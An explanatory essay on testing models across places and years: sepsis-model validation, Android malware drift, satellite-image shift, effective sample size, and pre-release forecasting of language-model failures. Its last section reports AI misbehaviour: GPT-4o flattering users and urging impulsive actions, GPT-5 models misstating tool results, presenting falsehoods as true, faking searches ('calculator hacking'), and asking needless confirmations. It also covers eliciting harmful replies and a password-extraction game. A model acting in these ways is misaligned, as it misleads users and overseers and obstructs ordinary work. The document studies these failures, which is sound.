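Dutta and colleagues' hospitals included two critical access hospitals, a US category for small, mostly rural ones. Together they had 102 sepsis cases in 11,215 encounters, so φ is 0.0091. Suppose they want to know the ratio to within 10%, at 95% confidence. The standard error then has to be ln(1.1)/1.96, or 0.0486, and

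*N* = 0.9909/(0.0091 × 0.0486²) ≈ 46,000 encounters,

with about 420 sepsis cases among them. The 11,215 encounters took five and a half months, so the two hospitals would need nearly two years between them. One hospital with half their patients would need nearly four, by which time the model or the patients might well have changed.

The older rule is less demanding but is enough for some purposes. A hundred cases estimate the ratio only to within about 20%. But Dutta and colleagues' 102 cases gave an AUROC of 0.89 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.86 to 0.92, which is precise enough to show that the model ranks patients well in small hospitals. A sample of that size is less useful for setting a threshold. If a threshold caught 60% of the 102 cases, the true rate could be from about 50% to 70%.

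A hospital using Epic's second version would also have to convert the scores into risks before it could calculate the ratio, because the scores are not probabilities. A score of 60, for example, does not mean a 60% risk.

### Does another hospital's study count?

In *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, an editorial on the Michigan study, Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) fault Epic for not publishing a validation study and stress the importance of external validation, which means testing a model on data from outside the sample used to develop it. Many in medicine think a model must pass such a test before hospitals use it. The first version of Epic's model shows what can happen without this requirement, since hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before Michigan's researchers found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

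Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *All models are local*, argue that passing such a test would have shown little. Researchers often choose an external dataset because it is available, so a good result supports a claim about that hospital in that period and little else. Many models also depend on how a hospital works, such as which tests staff order and when. Youssef and colleagues would wonder how a model for predicting readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. They also point out that a good AUROC does not show that a model helps patients.

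Youssef and colleagues propose recurring local validation, which they suggest may make external validation unnecessary. A hospital first tests the model on its own past records. It then runs the model in silent mode, recording the scores without showing them to staff, and compares them with what happens to the patients. It adjusts the model if necessary, switches on the alerts, and repeats the checks for as long as the model is in use.

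In *There Is No Such Thing as a Validated Prediction Model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) draw a different conclusion from similar premises. They argue that no study can permanently validate a model, because patients and methods of measurement differ between places and change over time. But they want more external studies, designed to find out how much performance varies and whether a model needs updating. Walston and colleagues note that TRIPOD+AI, the current reporting guideline for medical prediction models, replaced the term "validation" with "evaluation".

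Youssef and colleagues go too far in suggesting that hospitals could do without external studies. In 2022, a hospital considering the first version could have learned for free from the Michigan results that the model might add very little to what its doctors already knew. Ning, Volovici and colleagues (2023) warn in *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* that a bad result elsewhere may come from differences in the data rather than a fault in the model. That explanation becomes less plausible once several hospitals have found the same weakness. External studies are also often independent of both the seller and the buyer, whereas a hospital that has already paid for a model may be reluctant to find that it doesn't work.

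Their case for testing locally is much stronger, especially for the second version, which each hospital adjusts to its own records. No other hospital has tested quite the same model, so Michigan's results are evidence about Epic's method of adjustment, and only indirectly about the version a hospital in Ohio is running. D'Amour and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds.

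The proposal's recurring checks are harder to carry out than the first one. Silent mode works before the alerts are turned on, but once doctors start responding to them, the records no longer show what would have happened without the model. Ideally, the four health systems in the 2026 study would have tested both versions silently at the same time, but they relied on the alerts to care for patients and could not switch them off. Wong and colleagues say this problem has no standard solution.

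### What a small hospital can afford

Local validation takes the least work per patient at hospitals that already have researchers and large databases. The two small hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study belonged to a system that matched the model's inputs to its own records and trained it on about 250,000 encounters. The two hospitals alone would have needed about ten years to collect that many. Youssef and colleagues reply that even a small amount of local data can help adjust a model. That is plausible for moving a threshold, but less plausible for retraining hundreds of decision trees.

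Checking the model repeatedly over time is even harder. At the rate Dutta and colleagues observed, each of the two hospitals would have around 110 sepsis cases a year. If the model caught 60% of them in one year, its measured sensitivity would have to fall by about 13 points the next year before the hospital could rule out chance. A slow decline could therefore go unnoticed for years. Judging a model from few sites and short periods is a problem in other fields too.

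Small hospitals can still check the number of alerts, because they can count them without determining who had sepsis. The two hospitals saw about 2,000 patients a month. If the model flagged a fifth of them, a month in silent mode would measure that share to within two percentage points, and managers could decide whether nurses could handle the alerts. Repeating the count every week would have detected the change in alerts in spring 2020.

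For accuracy, they will have to rely partly on other hospitals, by pooling cases or borrowing results from places like their own, but it is hard to know which places are alike. Ning and colleagues describe a German score that predicts whether a patient's heart will restart after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. In the German data, 44% of patients' hearts restarted. The score was poorly calibrated for some groups of patients in two European studies with rates of 44% and 50%, but well calibrated in a third with a rate of 28%. The score therefore did worse in the population whose rate was closest to Germany's than in the one whose rate was furthest from it.

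## Testing across years and across places: malware detectors and satellite images

Michigan researchers tested the Epic sepsis model on data from a different hospital and different years than the data Epic used to build it, so their result could not separate the effect of place from the effect of time. Research on malicious phone apps comes closer to isolating the effect of time, because the apps are dated and researchers can train a detector on one year's apps and test it on the next year's.

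### Detectors that trained on the future

Published Android malware detectors had reached F1 scores as high as 0.99. The F1 score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision (*P*) is the share of flagged apps that are malicious and recall (*R*) is the share of malicious apps that the detector flags. A detector needs both to be high to score well. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that the way researchers split their data had inflated such scores.

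The usual method was ten-fold cross-validation, in which researchers divide the apps at random into ten parts and test the detector on each part after training it on the other nine. But malware comes in families of closely related variants, and a random split scatters each family across training and test data. If a variant has only two relatives in the dataset, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them is in the training data when the variant is tested. A deployed detector has seen no members of a new family when it first appears, so a random split in effect lets the detector train on future data.

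To measure the effect, Pendlebury and colleagues took 129,728 apps from AndroZoo, a public archive, covering January 2014 to December 2016. They counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and as harmless if none did, and they left out the rest. About 10% of the sample was malicious, in line with estimates for Android at the time. They tested two well-known detectors. Drebin uses features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid models which functions in an app call which others.

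| How the researchers split the apps | Drebin, F1 | MaMaDroid, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| At random (ten-fold cross-validation) | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Testing on apps older than some of the training apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row resembles real use. Over those two years Drebin's average recall was 0.48, so it missed about half of the malicious apps. The third row has a less obvious flaw. If all the malicious apps predate some new Android function, a detector can learn that any app using the function is harmless, and so score well by recognising an app's age.

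### Three rules and a measure

Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for a valid test. Every training app must be older than every test app. Within each test period, the malicious and harmless apps must come from the same dates. The test set must contain malware in about the proportion that users encounter.

They call a breach of the last rule "spatial bias". The term refers to unrealistic proportions of malicious and harmless apps, not to geography or spatial validation.

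The proportion of malicious apps matters because precision depends on it. Suppose a detector catches half of all malicious apps and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it catches 50 and raises 18 false alarms, so its F1 is 0.60. If 900 are malicious, it catches 450 and raises 2 false alarms, and its F1 rises to 0.67 although the detector has not changed.

The distortion can be much larger. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware in both training and testing, the unrealistic proportion hid the detectors' decay over time. Drebin scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96, even with the apps in chronological order. A program that flagged every app would score 0.95 on that test.

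To compare detectors that decay at different speeds, Pendlebury and colleagues score each one separately in *N* successive periods, usually months, and compute the area under time (AUT):

AUT = (1/(*N* − 1)) × Σ (*f*ₖ + *f*ₖ₊₁)/2,

where *f*ₖ is the score in period *k* and the sum runs from 1 to *N* − 1. A perfect detector gets 1. A detector that scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three periods has an AUT of 0.6, and so does one that scores 0.6 every time. The measure is useful for ranking detectors, but someone deciding how long to leave one in use needs the separate scores.

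Over 24 months, the AUT was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a deep-learning detector with the same inputs as Drebin. MaMaDroid had the best published score of the three, so a company choosing on that basis would have picked the worst detector. This is more serious than the result of the rebuilt ImageNet test, where accuracy fell but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

### Four years instead of two

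In the extended *TESSERACT* study, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) used 259,230 apps and continued the test to the end of 2018, again training only on data from 2014.

| Test year | Drebin, AUT | Deep learning, AUT |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

After two years, deep learning was slightly ahead, as in the first study. After four years, the two were nearly level, at 0.50 for Drebin and 0.49 for deep learning. Even a two-year test was too short to show which detector holds up better over time.

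The decline was also uneven. Drebin's quarterly score fell to 0.31 in early 2017 and recovered to 0.55 in the third quarter of 2018. A company that had validated the detector that summer and released it in October would have expected a score of 0.55, but the score for the fourth quarter was 0.14.

These figures describe a detector that nobody updates. When Kan and colleagues retrained every month on all the new apps, the four-year AUT rose to 0.79 for Drebin and 0.82 for deep learning, but this required about 201,000 labels. Labelling only the 1% of apps whose classifications were least certain required about 2,000 labels and gave AUTs of 0.63 and 0.65. They cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day, so this would take 25 days of work spread over four years. A time-ordered test therefore evaluates a detector together with its update schedule, and the release decision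 should cover both.

Other kinds of malware seem to change more slowly. A detector for Windows programs, trained on the first three months of 2017, had an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months, and one for PDF files reached 0.97. Kan and colleagues suggest that Windows and the PDF format are more stable than Android. That is plausible for Windows, though the researchers counted a Windows program as malicious only if at least 40 antivirus programs flagged it, which may have left the easier cases. The PDF result is much weaker evidence because the files, though they number more than 1.5 million, span only 14 weeks. Four of those weeks went to training, and Kan and colleagues concede that the remaining ten may be too short for any drift to appear.

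### One classifier, by year and by region

Malware research provides little evidence about place. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying distribution shift, includes a task that involves both place and time. A classifier sorts satellite images into 62 types of building and land use, such as "shopping mall" or "road bridge". *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), which uses the same data, lists 76,863 training images from 2002 to 2013, 11,327 test images from the same years and 22,108 test images from 2016 to 2018.

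The test images show locations absent from the training data, which does include images from all five world regions. The regional results therefore measure how well the classifier performs in each of those regions, not how well it would perform in a region with no training images.

| Accuracy | Images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All regions | 59.7% | 53.0% | −6.7 |
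| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% | −2.8 |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% | −3.5 |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% | −5.7 |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% | −10.8 |
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% | −36.8 |

On images from 2017, the last year, average accuracy was 48.1%. Accuracy in the worst region fell from 58.3% to 32.3%.

In this task, the large gap between regions appeared only when the period changed as well. Testing only by region, on images from the training years, would have placed Africa among the two best regions. Testing only by year would have shown a loss of 6.7 points. The actual accuracy on recent African images was 32%, whereas combining those two results would have suggested about 62%, or 58% if Oceania's larger loss were subtracted instead.

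A low score on new data can also mean that the new data are harder for any model. If wheat grows more densely in one country, any program that counts wheat heads will probably do worse there. *WILDS* checked for this by retraining the classifier on the same number of images, half of them from 2013 to 2018. On the recent test images, average accuracy rose from 53.0% to 57.4% and worst-region accuracy from 32.3% to 48.6%, so out-of-date training data caused much of the loss. The retrained model's worst-region accuracy on the older images was still higher, at 56.9%, and the cause of that remaining gap is harder to identify.

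Nobody has established why accuracy fell most in Africa. Oceania had even fewer training images and its accuracy fell much less, so a shortage of data cannot be the whole reason. *WILDS* points out that the African images contain more single homes and fewer recreational facilities, and suggests that African infrastructure may have changed faster. The new satellite sensor that came into use in 2014 is an unlikely cause, because accuracy declined gradually.

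The satellite task is not typical, because the researchers chose datasets in which performance fell sharply. They report that many of the shifts they tried on Amazon and Yelp reviews, including changes in time period, did little harm. A developer can't assume that changing both time and place will reduce performance this much elsewhere, but the satellite result is a good reason to test the combination.

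Another *WILDS* task is closer to spatial validation. A model estimates the wealth of villages in 23 African countries from satellite images, after training on 13 or 14 of the countries. The correlation between its estimates and survey results fell slightly, from 0.82 in the training countries to 0.78 in new ones. The researchers also calculated the correlation separately for urban and rural villages, and the lower of the two fell further, from 0.57 in the training countries to 0.45 in new ones. The overall correlation was higher partly because the model could distinguish urban villages from rural ones. It was less good at ranking villages within either group.

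Later work has often studied one kind of change at a time. *Wild-Time* (2022) is a benchmark for shifts over time, and its open-source code lets developers test on the satellite images and other dated collections. *OT on the Map* (2026) uses the same satellite images to study differences between places, and keeps only those from 2016 and 2017 to minimize the effect of time. It also replaces the continents with 25 countries or regions, because places within a continent vary so much. But these 25 have the most training images, so the comparison leaves out the places where a lack of data is most likely to cause trouble.

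Gupta, Péter and colleagues (2026), in *Geographically Weighted Surrogate Models for Rapid Small-Area Chronic Disease Estimation*, trained models on 2021 data to estimate how common ten chronic conditions are in about 3,100 US counties, then applied them unchanged to the same counties in 2022 and 2023. The average correlation with official estimates was 0.94 for stroke and 0.91 for diabetes, but 0.70 for depression and 0.67 for asthma. The good results are unsurprising because the rates of most chronic diseases change slowly. The official estimates also come from a statistical model, so the correlations measure agreement between models. The test does not cover new counties in a new year.

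### Why more records may add little

The PDF test had over a million files but covered only ten weeks, so those files may have been equivalent to only a small number of independent ones. That number is called the effective sample size, and its calculation is easiest to follow for patients at one hospital.

Suppose a developer tests a diagnostic model on *n* of them and wants to know its average accuracy across all hospitals. Let σ² be the variance of a single result (right or wrong), and let ρ be the correlation between the results of two patients at the same hospital. Each result is correlated with *n* − 1 others, so the variance of the average is

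(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

For independent patients it would be σ²/*n*. The effective sample size is therefore

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.02 and 50,000 patients, the denominator is about 1,001 and the effective sample size, *n*ₑ, is about 50. The first 500 patients alone give an *n*ₑ of about 46. The effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many patients the hospital adds.

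If average accuracy is 80%, a correlation of only 0.02 means that the true accuracies of individual hospitals have a standard deviation of 5.7 points, which would be ordinary in medicine. The developer learns far more from the same 50,000 patients if they come from many hospitals.

| How the 50,000 patients are spread | Effective sample size | 95% margin of error for average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
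| 1 hospital | 50 | 11 points |
| 20 hospitals, 2,500 patients each | 980 | 2.5 points |
| 100 hospitals, 500 patients each | 4,550 | 1.2 points |
| 1,000 hospitals, 50 patients each | 25,000 | 0.5 points |

The effective sample size depends on the question. The 50,000 patients from one hospital are enough to estimate the model's accuracy there to within 0.4 points, but they are a poor guide to its accuracy at other hospitals.

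Days resemble each other too. Suppose a model's score on one day has a correlation of 0.9 with its score the next day, 0.81 with the day after that, and so on. Adding up a day's correlations with itself and with the days on both sides gives

1 + 2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 1 + 2 × 9 = 19.

A long run of *n* daily scores is then worth about *n*/19 independent scores, so a year of daily scores is worth about 19 independent ones. Scoring the model every hour would hardly help, because the extra scores would mostly repeat the daily ones.

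This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the correlation fades within weeks (to 0.04 after 30 days). Correlation caused by seasons or lasting changes does not fade that way. A year of data includes only one winter, so it can't show how much winters differ. If one winter in five has an epidemic severe enough to disrupt the model's performance, a developer would have to watch 14 winters to have a 95% chance of including one. Testing 14 hospitals in a single winter is no substitute if the same epidemic would reach either all of them or none.

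Overlapping data reduce the effective number of years further. Gupta and colleagues draw most of their inputs from five-year census averages, and the averages for their two test years have four years in common. The second test year therefore adds much less evidence than one would expect from its 3,100 counties.

### Places can be sampled, but years have to pass

A developer with enough money can test at 20 hospitals in the same month. Twenty winters take 20 years.

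Developers can also sample places at random. If they draw hospitals this way from a list, they can use ordinary statistics to support a claim about the others on it. *WILDS* assigned countries to training and testing at random for its poverty task. Real test sites are more often volunteers with good records and research staff, which weakens the claim, but developers could in principle fix this by choosing sites randomly.

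A random sample of years can't include future ones, so a time-ordered test supports a forecast only if the coming year will differ from the training data about as much as the test year did. Drebin's score fell from 0.55 to 0.14 between neighbouring quarters, which shows how badly that assumption can fail.

The most recent data may not be usable. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their dataset at December 2016 partly because antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. A test with trustworthy labels therefore reflects conditions from at least a year before anyone reads the result, and the gap grows while the system is in use. Tests at new sites also become outdated as conditions there change.

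Researchers in medicine disagree about whether testing on later patients counts as external validation. Walston and colleagues report that the main guidelines count it, since those patients' data were not used to develop the model. That is defensible, but the term then covers very different evidence. A later test at the same hospital usually involves the same equipment and a similar population, while a test at another hospital during the same months involves the same season and epidemics. If a report says only "externally validated", readers can't tell which risk the developer checked.

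When the archive is fixed, a longer test period leaves only older data for training. Kan and colleagues had five years of apps, and a four-year test left them only 2014 to train on. A company releasing a detector in 2019 would have trained it on much newer apps, so the later part of the test measures a detector that nobody would release. A longer test period also covers more seasons but includes older records, and the same trade-off arises with logs of chat conversations.

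Repeating a shorter test from several starting points can ease the problem. Five years of data allow four one-year tests, each with training data from the year before. Kan and colleagues did something similar when they also trained on data from 2015 and from 2016 and tested each time on the following two years. Repetition shows whether the first-year loss is usually the same size, although each result comes from a differently trained detector.

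### How many sites, and how long a period

The number of sites needed depends on the claim. For a claim about average accuracy, a developer should collect a few times 1/ρ patients at each site and then add more sites. In the hospital example, 1/ρ is 50. Testing 200 patients at each of 17 randomly chosen hospitals, 3,400 in all, gives a margin of error of 3 points, compared with 11 points for 50,000 patients at one hospital. The developer has to estimate ρ from a pilot at several sites, and if the estimate is rough, that is a reason to add sites rather than patients.

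To support a claim that few sites will have serious trouble, a developer needs to test more sites. The zero-failure bound applies, with each site as one trial. If the system performs acceptably at 29 randomly chosen sites, the developer can be 95% confident that it would fail at fewer than one site in ten. Acceptable performance at four sites, the number of health systems in the 2026 sepsis study, would still be compatible with failure at just over half of all sites. If the operating domain includes a region that differs from the rest, as Africa did in the satellite task, the developer needs to test enough sites there to get a separate result for that region.

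The test period should run from the end of the training data to the system's next update, including any delay before deployment. If labels take a year to settle and approval takes another six months, a detector is 18 months out of date when it is first used. In Kan and colleagues' test, Drebin scored 0.75 in the first three months after its training data ended and 0.57 in months 19 to 21. A company with those delays should expect to start at the lower score.

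The period should also include at least one full cycle of any season that affects the system, and several if the seasons vary. If they vary too much for any practical test to cover, the developer has to monitor the system in use instead. A known break, such as a new operating system or an epidemic, is a reason to restart the period, because earlier records describe conditions that no longer hold.

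Each time slot within the period has to be short enough to reveal a trend but contain enough apps to measure it. Pendlebury and colleagues aim for at least 1,000 apps per slot, which in their data meant using months. If 10% of those apps are malware, a slot has about 100 malicious apps, and a recall near 50% is uncertain by about 10 points either way. A fall of that size could therefore be chance in a single month, though probably not over three months.

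Finally, some sites should stay out of training altogether, so that the developer can test the system on new places in a new period. With 30 sites and three years of data, a developer could train on 20 sites in the first two years. Testing on the other 10 sites in those same years measures the effect of place, and testing on the original 20 in the third year measures the effect of time. Testing on the 10 in the third year shows whether changing both lowers performance more than expected from the separate effects.

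## Forecasting a language model's failures before release

Developers usually test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but users may send the released model billions a day. If 1,000 test queries produce no harmful reply, the zero-failure bound still allows a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3 million harmful replies per billion queries. A faulty release also reaches many people at once. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025.

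Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to forecast a language model's failures before release. Anthropic's method extrapolates from the riskiest test queries to far larger numbers of queries, while OpenAI's uses the new model to replay past conversations.

### How close a query comes to failure

A language model's output is partly random, so a query that gets a refusal once may get a harmful answer when it is sent again. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single reply to it shows a given behaviour, such as explaining how to make a dangerous chemical. A developer who measures these probabilities can distinguish a query with a probability of 1 in 1,000 from one with a probability of 1 in a billion, even if both pass a test.

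Even when a language model's most likely reply to a harmful request is safe, it is common for some of its other possible replies to be harmful. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Only 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer when they took the model's most likely reply, but 74% got at least one when they drew 10,000 replies to each request.

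The highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries, because more queries are more likely to include an unusually effective one. Jones and colleagues forecast this growth with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*),

which rises as *p* rises. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For the highest scores, they assume that the logarithm of this share follows a straight line:

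ln *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*.

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. The highest score among *n* queries should be close to the one that a share 1/*n* of all queries exceed, so setting *S* = 1/*n* gives the forecast

ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives a tenth-highest elicitation probability of 1 in a million (10^−6) and a highest of 1 in 10,000 (10^−4). Going from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1% shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. On a straight line, each further factor of ten shrinks it by a third of its remaining size. The highest probability should be about 10^−2.67, or 1 in 460, among 10,000 queries and about 10^−1.78, or 1 in 60, among 100,000. The developer can forecast a serious weakness even if no reply in the test was harmful.

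### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues' main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a language model wrote 100,000 queries asking for instructions. The researchers used a small sample of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger sample.

Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes tested. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

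The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the dangerous error because they can lead a developer to release a model that is riskier than it seems.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence that the researchers had written in advance. This is quick to compute, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, they drew 100 to 500 replies to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key term. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, but 500 replies cannot measure probabilities far below 1 in 500, so this experiment tested the method on much more common failures.

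Many small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 50,000, there is an 86% chance that at least one gets a harmful reply. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk from 1,000 test queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

The method assumes no distribution shift. This was true by design in the experiments, because the small and large samples came from the same source. After release, the distribution can shift as users find new uses for the model and people who want to misuse it adapt to its defences.

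Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude in their experiments, and they think that reaching billions of queries would take only slightly more. That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, and a trend that is linear over the first three may not stay linear over the rest.

### Tests on real users' messages and on rewordings

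Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Using messages marked as toxic, they measured the probability that each of eleven open models would begin its reply with an offensive word. The largest model had over 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. The forecast was too low for all eleven. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 messages was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for a set only eight times as large.

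The forecast can fail if the test lacks a rare but dangerous kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum built a game in which users try to make a model reveal a password, and 0.32% of the prompts use a much stronger attack than the rest. A random test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these, in which case the line describes only the weaker attacks. A set of 891 will usually contain at least one. The forecast is also too low if the highest scores climb faster than a straight line.

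Random error, by contrast, tends to raise the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum show that fitting the line the usual way to ten points makes the forecast too high on average. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues saw relatively few underestimates. All their queries about a substance came from the same model following the same instruction, so a small sample was unlikely to miss a whole kind of query. The 34% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often the method will underestimate risk among real users.

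Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself until the forecast becomes accurate. In the password game, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60, and a gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic messages. When they left out a safeguard and kept the same test prompts throughout, training improved the forecast partly by raising the highest probability of leaking the password from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore blocks training signals that would raise a prompt's risk. They have tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

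Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of any harmful reply, rather than relying on one prewritten sentence. They sampled from a deliberately less safe version of the model and corrected for the difference, much as accelerated driving simulation corrects for its extra danger. They applied this method to 7,725 queries, made up of 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. Estimates from 30% of the queries predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70% well.

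This was an easier test than a real release. The larger set was little more than twice the size of the smaller one, and a random split puts rewordings of nearly every request on both sides, just as random splits scattered malware families across training and test data. A test with only one wording of each request can miss most of the risk. For one request, about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Llama 3.1 8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the most effective of the 25 rewordings.

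### A release that passed its tests

Extreme-value forecasting works only for behaviour that the developer has thought to measure. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

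*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations did not catch the problem with the update, and that the company had asked its testers to focus on tone and style without mentioning sycophancy. Some testers said the model seemed slightly "off". But the results were positive in A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's, and OpenAI released the update.

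The tests missed this failure because they measured the wrong thing. A user who enjoys flattery may rate a flattering reply highly, so a measure based on approval can improve as the behaviour gets worse. More test queries would probably not have helped, because the failure was common enough for users to notice within days. Unrealistic contexts weren't the whole problem either, since the A/B tests involved real users. Techyes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its offline evaluations weren't "broad or deep enough" and that its A/B tests lacked the right signals.

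Companies face this decision often. Willison (2025) notes that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch.

### Replaying past conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which looks for unexpected behaviour as well as measuring known kinds. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

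1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Add any new kind to the list of known ones, write fixed grading instructions for each, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
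5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. Another OpenAI model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the results of a web search. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the forecasts are weaker evidence about those cases.

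Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts for the latest release, GPT-5.4, on 6 March 2026, before the model came out. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The revised forecasts were a fair test of the method, but they came too late to inform the decision to release the model. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

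### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Williams and colleagues first compared Deployment Simulation with Challenging Prompts, a test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, they found 13 cases where the rate of one kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

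Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content. The test set had produced no extremist replies from any of the models, so it could not predict a change. Without that category, Deployment Simulation is right 9 times out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 times out of 10, a gap that chance could easily produce. But the lack of extremist replies in the test set is still a real weakness, because their rate in use rose more than fivefold with GPT-5.4.

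Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also compared the forecasts with the assumption that every rate would match the previous model's, GPT-5.2. Deployment Simulation was closer for 11 of 20 behaviours, but its overall score was no better (*p* = 0.66).

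| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

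The method did best on the first row, where the rate more than tripled and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. It did worst on the last row, calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The method predicted that the rate would fall to less than a sixth of its earlier level, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. The method scored worse overall than the other approach, but without this error the two would have scored about the same.

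Deployment Simulation was closer than the no-change assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the 9 others. This is some evidence that it works best where a forecast is most useful, but a developer doesn't know before release which group a behaviour will fall into.

There is less evidence that the audit for new behaviour works. When Williams and colleagues ran it on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, which had first appeared with that model and was the only new misbehaviour they knew of in the whole period. An audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found nothing new. They take this as evidence that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, but the calculation assumes that the audit never misses a kind that appears at least ten times. The only support for that assumption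 is that the audit found calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

OpenAI does not expect the method, as used in these experiments, to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations, but it would happen about 100 times a day in a service with a billion daily conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. Extreme-value forecasting might also help with behaviours the developer has already named.

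### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users' conversations change after the release, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model will run. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations once it was in use. The ratio of the forecast to the real rate then splits into two factors:

forecast / real rate = (replay on old conversations / replay on new conversations) × (replay on new conversations / real rate).

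The first factor measures the effect of the changed conversations, and the second measures the effect of the unfaithful environment. If the first effect halves the forecast and the second cuts it to a third, the forecast is six times too low. If one doubles the forecast and the other halves it, they cancel and the forecast looks perfect.

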